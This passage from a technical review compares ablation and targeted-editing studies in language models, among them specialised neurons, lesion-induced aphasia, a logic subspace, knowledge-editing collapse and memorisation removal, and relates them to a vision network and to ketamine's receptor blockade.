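This method would miss the components whose loss breaks every ability. A super activation is the same for every prompt, so it cancels when one version is subtracted from the other. Massive activations also typically occur at the first token, but Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last. Scoring the first token would often have given zero anyway, because both versions often begin with the same token and later tokens can't affect it.

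The two findings can therefore be true of the same network, and there is direct evidence of this from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the six models in which Han and colleagues found separate domains. Replacing the values of about 2,400 selected neurons in that model lowered accuracy in the other domains by 2.3 points. Yet Qin and colleagues made the same model collapse by zeroing just three neurons. They had found those neurons by adding strong noise to the prompt, which can change even signals that are the same for every normal prompt.

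Kisako and colleagues also used paired inputs, and their method has a similar limitation. To test whether a set of connections is sufficient for a task, they kept those connections at their normal values and gave every other connection the value it has on the altered problem. Anything that works identically on both problems keeps working during this test, so the selected connections can seem sufficient even when they depend on much else. They also warn that two tasks are not necessarily independent just because their selected connections overlap little. In some of their tests, the connections selected for one task supported another task better than the small overlap would suggest, perhaps because a few shared connections have a large effect.

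Han and colleagues also tried other kinds of ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Averaged equally over the four domains, the within-domain loss was 18.3 points when they inserted values from the alternative problem, 5.0 when they set the neurons to zero, and 4.5 when they used average values. The loss on other domains fell from 2.0 points with inserted values to about 0.6 with the other two methods. These controls show that the damage is selective even without misleading values. But they also suggest that most of the 18.3 points is what Li and Janson call spoofing, where the neurons give the rest of the model evidence for the wrong answer. The model keeps most of its ability when the neurons are removed, so other components must be able to do much of the same work. These controls ablate the same selected neurons, so they provide no information about components that the selection missed.

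### Neurons that several domains share

Even the selected neurons are only partly separated by domain. The overlap between domains is 3.0%, which is 60 times the overlap of about 0.05% expected between two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons. The important neurons are concentrated in certain layers, which would raise the overlap, but that alone is unlikely to produce so large a difference.

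Sharing increases when the selection includes more neurons. The table's overlaps are averages over the six models, and its losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with equal weight for each domain.

| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
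| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

When the selection is widened to 5% of neurons, the neurons selected for tasks from different domains overlap nearly as much as those for tasks from the same domain, and ablating one domain's neurons considerably damages performance in the others. Han and colleagues attribute this to the wider selection including weaker, less specialised neurons. That seems right, but it means that the modular neurons are a small, strongly specialised group within a larger population that several domains share.

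They also label neurons "shared" if they were in the top 0.1% selected for two or more domains, and plot how these neurons are distributed across the layers. They don't report ablating the shared neurons on their own, which would show whether losing them impairs several domains at once. Even this group would exclude components that are equally active on both versions of a problem, as well as attention heads, since the study considered only MLP neurons. It could also easily miss mechanisms spread thinly over many neurons, like the J-space.

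The specialised neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, but the language neurons also appear in early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the models parse the text first and reason about it later. Their measure of importance may contribute to this result. In several language tasks, the word that changes is the last one, as in "The actress" and "The actresses", so the two versions differ at the scored position from the first layer. In the arithmetic tasks, both versions can end in an equals sign, so no neuron at that position can respond to the change until attention has brought in information about the altered number.

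### Aphasia in damaged models

Brain damage can also impair some parts of language more than others, a condition called aphasia. Neurologists recognise several types, each with its own combination of symptoms. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested whether damaged language models produce similar combinations.

They used five models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix, in one layer at a time. Four of the seven matrices they tested belong to attention (query, key, value and output) and three to the MLP (gate, up and down). The damaged models answered prompts that included describing a scene and repeating a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of clinical recordings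 and transcripts. Of these, 5,000 came from people with one of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from a control group.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language specialists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human samples and three in the models' output. Of the 306 human samples, 50 fitted one of the classical types of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did. Two earlier studies had reported that damaged models reproduce human types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblance when they looked for the best matches, but much larger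 differences.

Some of the repetition probably has little to do with the damage. The models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops. Models trained to follow instructions also had 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, so some of the counted symptoms may be how small base models normally continue a text.

The location of the damage made a modest difference. MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and on errors that resemble mispronunciation. Damage to early layers tended to affect grammar and meaning, and damage in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. Setting the weights to their average instead of zero gave similar results.

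This is compatible with the finding of specialised neurons. A stroke destroys neighbouring brain tissue, which often has related functions. In a transformer, neurons that serve the same domain need not be near each other. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four domains in the same layers, so zeroing a whole matrix is likely to disrupt all four domains together. Roll and colleagues also tested only language, which is a single domain in Han's study. Their results suggest that a matrix in one layer is not equivalent to a brain area, but they leave open whether a scattered set of neurons could be.

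In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once to see the difference between attention and the MLP again. This may be because larger models have more redundancy, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Why other searches found less

Brain researchers find specialised regions with a localiser, a test that compares activity during a task with activity in a matched control condition. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied this test to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They compared each unit's responses to 240 sentences with its responses to 240 strings of invented words, and selected the units whose responses differed most reliably. These units were individual dimensions of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons.

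Ablating the top 1% of these language units severely impaired grammar and other language abilities in all ten models, while ablating random units had little effect. Ablating even 0.125% caused a clear loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localisers for other abilities, but found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social inference in only four.

The language result may also be less specific than it appears. After the ablation, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with little but repetitions of "fool". A model in that state would probably fail any task that involves writing, so the damage could be general. There is some evidence that it was selective, since performance fell much more on judging grammar and sentiment than on certain tests of inference between sentences. The units also responded more to ordinary language than to equations or code,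 though activity alone doesn't show what they are necessary for.

A follow-up by the same group had more negative results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To locate mathematics units, they compared activations on difficult and easy arithmetic. To locate social reasoning units, they compared activations on ten stories about a person's false belief and ten about an outdated photograph. Ablating the top 1% of units did no more damage than ablating random units or those with the lowest activation. On one mathematics test, ablating the lowest units did significantly more damage than ablating the top ones. Ablating the mathematics units also impaired social reasoning more than ablating the social units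 did.

Han and colleagues found separate domains, while Jamaa and colleagues didn't. Model size can't explain the difference, because four models appear in both studies: Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Kisako and colleagues also separated arithmetic from language in much smaller models.

The choice of unit probably matters. Zeroing a dimension of the stream, unlike zeroing an MLP neuron, removes contributions from many unrelated computations and may also remove a massive activation. A dimension can also be strongly negative, so if "lowest" includes large negative values, zeroing the lowest units would delete strong signals, which could be why they made such a poor control. But the choice of unit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because for language the localiser found units of the same kind that had a large effect.

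The selection method seems more important. A localiser ranks units by how differently they respond, whereas attribution patching also accounts for whether the response affects the answer. A unit may respond to the difficulty of a sum, or to the mention of a photograph in a story, without contributing to the solution. In the invented example, a localiser would rank the first two neurons equally, although only one influences the verb.

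The contrasts also differ in how much they subtract. Strings of invented words require little of the processing that a sentence does, so subtracting them leaves most of what the model uses for language. Easy arithmetic requires much the same operations as difficult arithmetic, so subtracting it removes most of what a researcher would want to find. Minimal pairs subtract even more, but they isolate information that determines the answer, and Han and colleagues had hundreds or thousands of pairs for each task instead of ten stories in each condition.

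The type of ablation explains some of the difference in how much damage occurs, since zeroing neurons does much less damage than giving them misleading values. It can't explain the lack of selectivity, because Han and colleagues still found selective damage when they zeroed neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. No study has yet changed these factors one at a time. A direct test would rank the same MLP neurons in the same model by both methods, then zero equal numbers from each ranking.

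### Faces and scenes in a vision network

Localisers can work well in simpler networks. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet, an eight-layer image network, on unlabelled pictures to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. They then used a standard set of images from brain research to find units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words.

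To measure recognition, Prince and colleagues trained a simple readout to sort the network's representations into 1,000 categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the top five, which happened 61.5% of the time in the intact network. Zeroing the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories this ablation affected most, while zeroing the scene units raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. The other kinds of unit showed similar dissociations. The researchers used separate images to choose the ten categories and to measure the loss, so the result isn't due to selecting chance fluctuations. When they zeroed random sets of the same number of units, no categories were especially affected.

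The units' activity was also a fair guide to their importance. The more strongly a category activated a group of units in the intact network, the more recognition of that category declined when the researchers zeroed those units (an average correlation of −0.57). This may be partly because each unit passes on only positive values, so an inactive unit contributes nothing to the next layer. A dimension of a language model's residual stream can also be negative, and its size is a much poorer guide to what it does.

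The network's units were less specialised than their labels suggest. Removing the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of categories such as "seat belt" whose pictures often include people. Removing the word units impaired recognition of insects. Prince and colleagues interpret the groups as parts of a single code that separates all kinds of images, rather than as independent modules. Selective damage is compatible with either interpretation, so the dissociations in language models don't by themselves show that those models are made of separate modules.

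## How targeted edits limit damage to other abilities

Ablating the neurons that matter for arithmetic also removes whatever else those neurons do. A targeted edit is meant to change one behaviour and leave the others as they were. Researchers have to choose which unit to alter, which data to use in selecting it, and which constraint to impose to protect other behaviour.

Removing an attention head or a layer deletes everything it adds to the residual stream. A targeted edit can instead change one direction in the stream, a few entries of a weight matrix or a handful of neurons. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, got three models to do tasks such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. They typically needed to adjust only 1 to 64 neurons in the attention heads, fewer than 0.1% of the total. But even a small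 edit can damage many abilities, as when zeroing a single super weight ruins Llama-7B.

Someone making a targeted edit starts with examples of a behaviour and looks for the unit that accounts for it. The examples therefore determine what the edit targets, and the edit may affect anything they have in common, including their format. Someone who ablates every head in turn needs data only to measure the results.

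Plain ablation removes part of a network without limiting the effect on its other abilities. Someone making a targeted edit can add a limit, for instance by penalising changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text, but this protects only the abilities they thought to include.

### What a projection removes

Networks store features in superposition, so few features are exactly perpendicular to a direction that an editor wants to remove. If another feature lies at an angle θ to that direction, projecting the direction out leaves the feature with 1 − cos²θ of its reading, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The feature loses 1% of its reading when cos θ is 0.1 and 36% when it is 0.6. Whether this harms a task depends on how later components use the reading. A neuron that only detects whether the feature is present may still work after a 36% loss, while one that compares two similar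 readings may not.

Projection can also create false readings. Suppose f is perpendicular to a third direction g, and both have a cosine of 0.6 with r. Before the edit, f has no effect on the reading along g. The edit subtracts 0.6·r from f, which leaves a reading of −0.36 along g even though g's feature is absent.

If an editor removes a subspace with k perpendicular directions, the fraction of a feature that is lost is the sum of its squared cosines with those directions. A feature with a cosine of 0.1 to each of 100 removed directions loses 100 × 1%, which is all of it. A random direction in d dimensions loses k/d on average, so if an editor removes two dimensions out of 4,096, an unrelated feature loses about 0.05%.

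Ablating a whole layer gives no such protection to what the layer wrote, because it deletes that contribution in every direction.

### A two-dimensional subspace for logic

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) looked for the smallest subspace that a model needs for one step of logical inference. Each problem gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model must answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. For example, "The lamp is old" does not follow from "If the lamp is old, it is green" and "The lamp is green", so the correct answer is 2.

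Their method, the minimal viable subspace, replaces the stream at one layer with

h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation on neutral text, and the columns of U span the subspace as before. The edit replaces everything outside the subspace with its average value at every token position, and the remaining layers run as usual. Kean and Boix-Adsera adjust U by gradient descent until the altered model's next-token probabilities are as close as possible to the intact model's, measured by KL divergence, so the search doesn't require correct answers. They repeat it at 15 depths and with different ranks (numbers of dimensions), looking for the lowest rank that preserves performance. Failing to find a smaller subspace doesn't prove that none exists.

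The search is a retain test because it tests whether the subspace is sufficient. The remove test uses the same U but replaces UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ, which sets the component in the subspace to its average and keeps everything else.

Retaining only two of 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, or one of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, left average accuracy on the logic problems at 96–99%, including problems with invented words and with phrasings that the search had not used. Removing these dimensions lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 50–51%, which is chance.

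The control tasks showed the opposite pattern. Removing the logic subspace had little effect on them or on the prediction of ordinary text, while keeping only that subspace badly impaired all of them. The control tasks included MMLU questions, remembering which words were in a list, multiplication and a text version of the Stroop test (naming the ink colour of a colour word).

Given the geometry above, removing almost any two directions should leave performance on the control tasks intact, provided the directions avoid the massive activations. Removing these two also eliminates performance on the logic problems, which is more informative because the removal is so small.

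The subspace's function is less clear. Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret it as core machinery for logic, comparable to a network in the human brain. But it may instead carry the result of an inference that earlier layers performed. Simple classifiers they trained on the activations could distinguish valid from invalid arguments almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen. Once earlier layers have determined whether an argument is valid, they only have to pass on one bit, which fits in a single direction. This would explain why the required rank falls with depth, and why Qwen's activations in the subspace separate neatly into valid and invalid. In Gemma, the activations also cluster by the form of the argument, so they may carry more than whether it is valid.

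Kean and Boix-Adsera tested whether the logic subspace merely holds the answer labels 1 and 2 by giving the models the same MMLU questions with the labels 1/2 and A/B. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the subspace lowered accuracy to 0% with the labels 1/2 and had no effect with A/B, so the subspace did hold the labels at that depth. At layer 22, accuracy with the labels 1/2 survived the removal, so the subspace can't merely hold the labels there.

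Both interventions impaired performance on PrOntoQA, a test that requires up to three steps of deduction. Its dependence on the subspace suggests that the two kinds of logic problem have something in common, but two dimensions evidently don't contain everything a longer deduction needs. The study covers only two models and one type of inference, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The clean separation appears only at selected layers. At layer 26 of Qwen, for example, retaining the logic subspace also restored the ability to tell sentences from strings of invented words, and at layer 30 it restored working memory.

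### Rewriting one stored fact

Researchers edit facts by changing weights, so the edit applies to every later prompt. The usual approach, locate-then-edit, goes back to a method called ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They found that recalling a fact depends mostly on a few MLP layers in the middle of the network, and treated the down projection W in these layers as a memory. The neurons' activations form a key k that encodes the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the output v = Wk is the value that contains the fact. To make the key k₁ retrieve a new value v₁, the editor can add to W the matrix

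ΔW = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

This also changes the output for any other key k₀ that isn't perpendicular to k₁:

ΔW·k₀ = (v₁ − Wk₁) · (k₁ᵀk₀) / (k₁ᵀk₁)

If two facts have keys of the same length, the fraction of an edit to one that also reaches the other is the cosine between their keys. A fact whose key has a cosine of 0.1 with the edited one receives 10% of the change. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads many edits over several layers and balances the success of those edits against limiting the error on other facts.

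Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the trade-off with a constraint. They collect the keys of the facts to be preserved as the columns of a matrix K₀, and require that

ΔW·K₀ = 0

Suppose an edit adds ΔW to a layer's weights W, and K₀ contains the keys for the facts to be preserved. If ΔWK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔW)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for those facts stays the same however large the edit is. Fang and colleagues call the set of matrices that meet this condition the null space of K₀. Their method multiplies the update by a projection P that keeps only the directions orthogonal to the preserved keys.

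Suppose the preserved key is (1, 0), the key to edit is (0.6, 0.8), and the edit should add R to that key's output. The ROME update is R·(0.6, 0.8), which changes the preserved fact's output by 0.6R. The constrained update can use only the second coordinate. It is R·(0, 1.25), which adds exactly R for the edited key and nothing for the preserved one. It is also 25% larger, so it has more effect on any key that has a large second coordinate and isn't in K₀. The closer the edited key lies to the preserved ones, the larger the update has to be. (AlphaEdit limits this by also penalising the size of the update and any change to earlier edits.)

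In practice the guarantee is approximate. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Almost every direction gets some use, so they treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. The method protects a fact outside the sample only to the extent that its key lies in directions the sample uses.

The AlphaEdit paper tested 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100, on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. In Llama 3 8B, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the edits. The score for leaving related facts unchanged fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit was clearly more selective, but it still disturbed many related facts. On a second set of edits, ZsRE, the corresponding score did not fall.

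### What happens after thousands of edits

Small disturbances can add up over many edits. For example, each edit might change the output for some unrelated fact by 2% of an edit's size. If these changes point in random directions, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits and reaches the size of a full edit after 2,500 edits. If they all point the same way, the total reaches that size after 50.

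By 2024, it was well known that repeated edits could damage a model's other abilities. Akshat Gupta and colleagues described how models first forgot gradually as edits accumulated and then collapsed. Fang and colleagues, who developed AlphaEdit, compared it with older methods on six general language tasks. The scores of models edited with the older methods fell close to zero by 2,000 edits, while models edited with AlphaEdit kept their original performance up to 3,000.

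Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that general abilities remain stable up to 3,000 edits, then extended the test to 10,000. Llama 3 8B's scores on several tasks declined steadily after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU, and from over 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. They suggest that the edits may use up the null space, which has a limited number of dimensions.

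The exact threshold is doubtful. At 5,000 edits, the edits themselves succeeded between 48% and 49% of the time in all four models, about what a coin toss would give, but at 10,000 the rate was back to 98% in GPT-J and 69% in Llama 3 8B. It is hard to see why a further 5,000 edits would repair a model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probability-based scores looked fine. Fixing a fault in the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, so they couldn't tell whether the editing or some remaining fault was responsible.

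AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma 2, perhaps because that model normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so an edit no longer adds the amount it was calculated to add. It failed on Phi-3 too, but Phi-3's evaluation results were almost random even before editing, so that failure is weak evidence against the method.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after 2,000 edits, with sharp declines in edit success and general language ability. This conflicts with the 3,000 edits that Suresh and Hariharan confirmed. Batch size might explain some of the difference, because the same paper found that making edits in a batch preserves general abilities better than making them in sequence.

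Longer edits seem to be more harmful. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that insert unstructured text instead of single facts. Two existing methods, AnyEdit and RECT, reduced accuracy on three classification tasks to nearly zero after 100 edits, and a third, MOSE, did so by 500. Guessing would score about half on these tasks, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers, like those that had lost their critical neurons. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduced MOSE, reported that the method preserved general abilities when researchers edited CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B. Evidently, a method that preserves abilities with one kind of edit won't necessarily do so with another. ManiEdit's own method kept scores near their original levels after 500 edits, but researchers with competing methods haven't tested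 it yet.

The standard evaluation of an edit can miss damage to other abilities, because it checks whether the edited fact changed, whether the model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded, and whether a few unrelated answers stayed the same. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested five pairings of a model and an editing method with their published settings. After 1,000 edits, the model in three of the pairings had fallen to chance on MMLU, although every edit had succeeded and the unrelated answers looked fine.

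Even MMLU can miss damage from edits. Anand also made 1,000 edits with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small low-rank matrices to the weights, and MMLU accuracy stayed the same to four decimal places. He then measured, for unedited facts, how strongly the model favored its remembered answer over a different answer in a passage inserted into the prompt. This preference varied 36% less from fact to fact than before, so the model had become worse at selecting which passages to follow. Having the model answer only when its confidence was high also became less effective at avoiding errors. A random weight change of the same size had hardly any such effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the loss.

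In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link the collapse of general abilities after repeated edits to the dominant singular directions of each weight matrix, the directions the matrix amplifies most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and general ability declines at the same pace. Their method, REVIVE, keeps edits from disrupting these directions, and they report that it substantially preserves general abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

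*EngramEdit* (2026) edits stored vectors instead of ordinary weights, in models that look up these vectors for short sequences of tokens. It changes only selected vectors, with an extra penalty for changing those that many texts use. After 5,000 edits, the average score on six general tasks was still above 96% of its original value. This is promising, but the method requires a model with that kind of memory. For methods that edit ordinary weights, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of every method it tested on Llama 3.1 8B declined over long sequences of edits, though not all at the same point.

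### Removing a language from the middle layers

Edits to activations can have hidden side effects as well. Some researchers have tried to improve multilingual mathematics by suppressing the directions that differ between languages in a model's middle layers, on the theory that they interfere with reasoning. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined what this does. They estimated a language subspace from the same problems in eleven languages and edited the stream with

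h′ = h − λUUᵀh

where λ is the strength of the edit and λ = 1 removes the subspace completely.

A classifier trained on intact activations often failed to recognise the language after the subspace was completely removed. At the selected layers, its accuracy fell to 24–36% in three of four models. But a new classifier trained on the edited activations was right more than 99.7% of the time, so information about the language remained in directions outside the subspace. Erasing a subspace therefore doesn't necessarily erase the information it seems to represent. The test doesn't show whether the model's later layers could still use that information, because they can't retrain themselves on the edited activations.

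They then tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B and checked whether each answer was correct and in the same language as the question.

| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten dimensions at half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One dimension at full strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The second edit gave the highest accuracy of all, partly because it shifted the model away from the language of the question. Someone who measured only accuracy would have mistaken this off-target effect for better reasoning. Punglia and colleagues got a similar gain of 1.78 points without editing the model, by giving the worked examples and the answer cue in English, but this cut the share of answers in the right language by 65 points.

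Only the third edit improved both together, by 1.60 points. The gain may be partly luck, because this edit was the best of 37 versions tested on 250 problems in eleven languages. Still, the narrowest removal harmed the language of the answers much less than the broader one did, as we would expect from the geometry.

### Removing memorised text

Editors can also select weight directions by curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage often depends on directions that have high curvature for that passage alone, so their average curvature over many texts is low. If one text in 1,000 has a curvature of 10 along some direction and the others have none, the average is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction along which every text has a curvature of 1. A high average therefore indicates a direction that many texts share.

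Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used loss curvature to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B. They divided weight matrices in three late MLP layers into components, each connecting one input direction to one output direction. They estimated each component's curvature by multiplying how strongly typical text activates its input direction by how strongly its output direction affects the loss. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total estimated curvature, and deleted the rest.

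The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. Perplexity rose only from 19.0 to 22.8, but the edit affected other abilities unevenly.

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
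| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the intact model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also impaired recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. For example, performance on naming a company's chief executive dropped by 78%, while performance on naming a country's largest city changed little.

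Merullo and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised many of the sums, or exact calculation may need directions that little else uses. Either way, keeping the directions with the highest average curvature protects what many texts have in common, but not abilities that rely on specialised directions.

BalancedSubnet, a more narrowly aimed edit, uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. It reduced recitation of the training passages to 6.0%. But relying on those examples also limited what it removed, and the model could still recite 60% of a set of historical quotations that were not among them, compared with 16% after the curvature edit.

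### Deletions that improve a model

Deleting weights can itself be a targeted edit. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved language models' performance on new tasks by setting fewer than 0.05% of their weights to zero and changing nothing else. They call the method Deletion Tuning, though they called it Bit-Mask Tuning in an earlier version of the work, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation*.

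The method considers only the gate projections of the MLPs. It leaves each weight W at its original value and gives it a trainable score G. During training the network uses

W · σ(αG), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The factor σ(αG) varies smoothly between 0 and 1, so training can adjust the scores G by gradient descent. As α increases, the factor moves towards 0 for negative scores and 1 for positive ones. At the end, the method deletes every weight with a negative score and keeps the rest.

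| Model and test | Before | Deletion Tuning | Training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 1.21% | 54.44% | 60.50% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 60.27% | 83.55% | 83.24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics tests | 40.18% | 52.32% | 51.89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, six mathematics tests | 49.41% | 58.54% | 58.43% |

The method matches full fine-tuning in the larger models but performs worse in the smaller ones. Deleting weights ranked as unimportant by a standard pruning score, without any training, changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points, so the gains come from learning which weights to delete.

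Much of the gain probably comes from abilities the models already had. The smallest Llama's initial score of 1.2% suggests that it wasn't giving its answers in a form the test accepted. The intact 8B model solved 95.3% of the GSM8K problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 99.6% after the deletions. On the harder tests, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 74.0% to 80.1% by the same measure, so some of the gain may come from new abilities.

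After Deletion Tuning, the three Llama models also stayed within one point of their original average on six unrelated tests. Full fine-tuning lowered the average by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and other methods lowered it by up to 5.4. One of these other methods trained a random 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning removes. Lu and colleagues conclude that deletion itself reduces forgetting. But random training and Deletion Tuning differ in which weights they change and in the values they allow, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. A fairer control would train the same weights that Deletion Tuning selects and let them take any value.

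## Receptor blockade and how its effects are measured

Brain cells communicate largely through chemicals that attach to receptors, proteins that change a cell's activity when the right molecule binds. A molecule that binds to a receptor is called a ligand, and the one the body makes for that receptor is its natural ligand. Agonists are natural or synthetic ligands that activate the receptor, while antagonists prevent its normal activation. A competitive antagonist does this by occupying the agonist's binding site without activating the receptor. Its binding is reversible, so enough agonist can displace it.

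An irreversible antagonist stays attached to the receptor and disables it no matter how much agonist is present. As *Long-acting κ opioid antagonists nor-BNI, GNTI and JDTic* explains, a reversible drug's effect depends on its current concentration, whereas an irreversible drug's effect depends on past exposure and outlasts the drug. For example, β-funaltrexamine bonds permanently to one type of opioid receptor and blocks it for a long time. It also binds reversibly to another type, which it briefly activates.

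### One receptor in many circuits

Many different brain circuits depend on the same type of receptor. One example is the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens in response to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. A drug that blocks this receptor can reach all of these circuits through the bloodstream, so it can disturb functions that otherwise have little in common.

The anaesthetic ketamine blocks NMDA receptors. In *Subanesthetic effects of the noncompetitive NMDA antagonist, ketamine, in humans*, Krystal and colleagues (1994) gave it to 19 healthy people in doses too small to cause anaesthesia. On three days, each person received a 40-minute infusion of a placebo, 0.1 mg of ketamine per kilogram of body weight, or 0.5 mg/kg. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which infusion was being given.

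| Test | Effect of ketamine |
|---|---|
| Staying alert during a monotonous task | Impaired |
| Verbal fluency | Impaired |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (working out a sorting rule that changes) | Impaired |
| Recalling words after a delay | Impaired |
| Recalling words immediately | Spared |
| Recalling words after a distraction | Spared |
| Mini-Mental State Examination (a short general check of cognition) | No significant effect |

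Ketamine also altered perception, made people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings, and produced behaviour resembling symptoms of schizophrenia. It raised levels of the hormones cortisol and prolactin, and slightly raised blood pressure.

The damage was broad but uneven. A normal score on the Mini-Mental State Examination may not show that ability was spared, because the test is easy for healthy adults, who can lose some ability and still score near the maximum. Delayed recall may also have suffered more than immediate recall because it is harder. Without another drug that has the opposite effect, this difference is only a single dissociation.

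*NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception* describes an experiment with a control for general effects such as drowsiness. Participants had to tell whether small lines formed a horizontal or a vertical figure against a background. The researchers compared their performance on this task and on a simple fixation task, since drowsiness alone should impair both.

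*Potential Mechanisms for the Ketamine-Induced Reduction of P3b Amplitudes* reports that in Krystal's study, 0.5 mg/kg of ketamine caused pronounced symptoms, while 0.1 mg/kg had hardly any effect. Two doses are too few to show where between them the symptoms begin, or whether some functions fail before others. A more recent review, *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, also finds that ketamine's effects on perception and sense of self depend largely on dose, and that they vary widely between people and even in the same person.

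Blocking an excitatory receptor can increase activity. Some NMDA receptors are on inhibitory neurons, and when ketamine blocks them, those neurons fire less and the cells they normally inhibit become more active. *Involvement of NMDA receptors containing the GluN2C subunit* (Tarrés-Gatius, Miquel-Rio and colleagues, 2020) describes this in a part of the thalamus, where blocking receptors on inhibitory neurons activates networks that link the thalamus to the cortex. Some of ketamine's effects may therefore come from excess activity in circuits downstream of the blocked receptors. The Space Invaders network failed in a similar way when it lost one inhibitory connection.

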